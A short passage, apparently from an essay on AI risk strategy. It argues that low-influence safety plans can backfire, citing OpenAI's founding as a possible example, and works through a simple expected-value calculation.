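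But when influence is this small, side effects can easily outweigh the benefit. OpenAI's founders also thought there was still time to make AI safer, and they may have made it more dangerous. A plan that would reduce the risk by 0.1 points if it works and increase it by 0.2 if it backfires reduces the risk on average only if it is more than twice as likely to work as to backfire.
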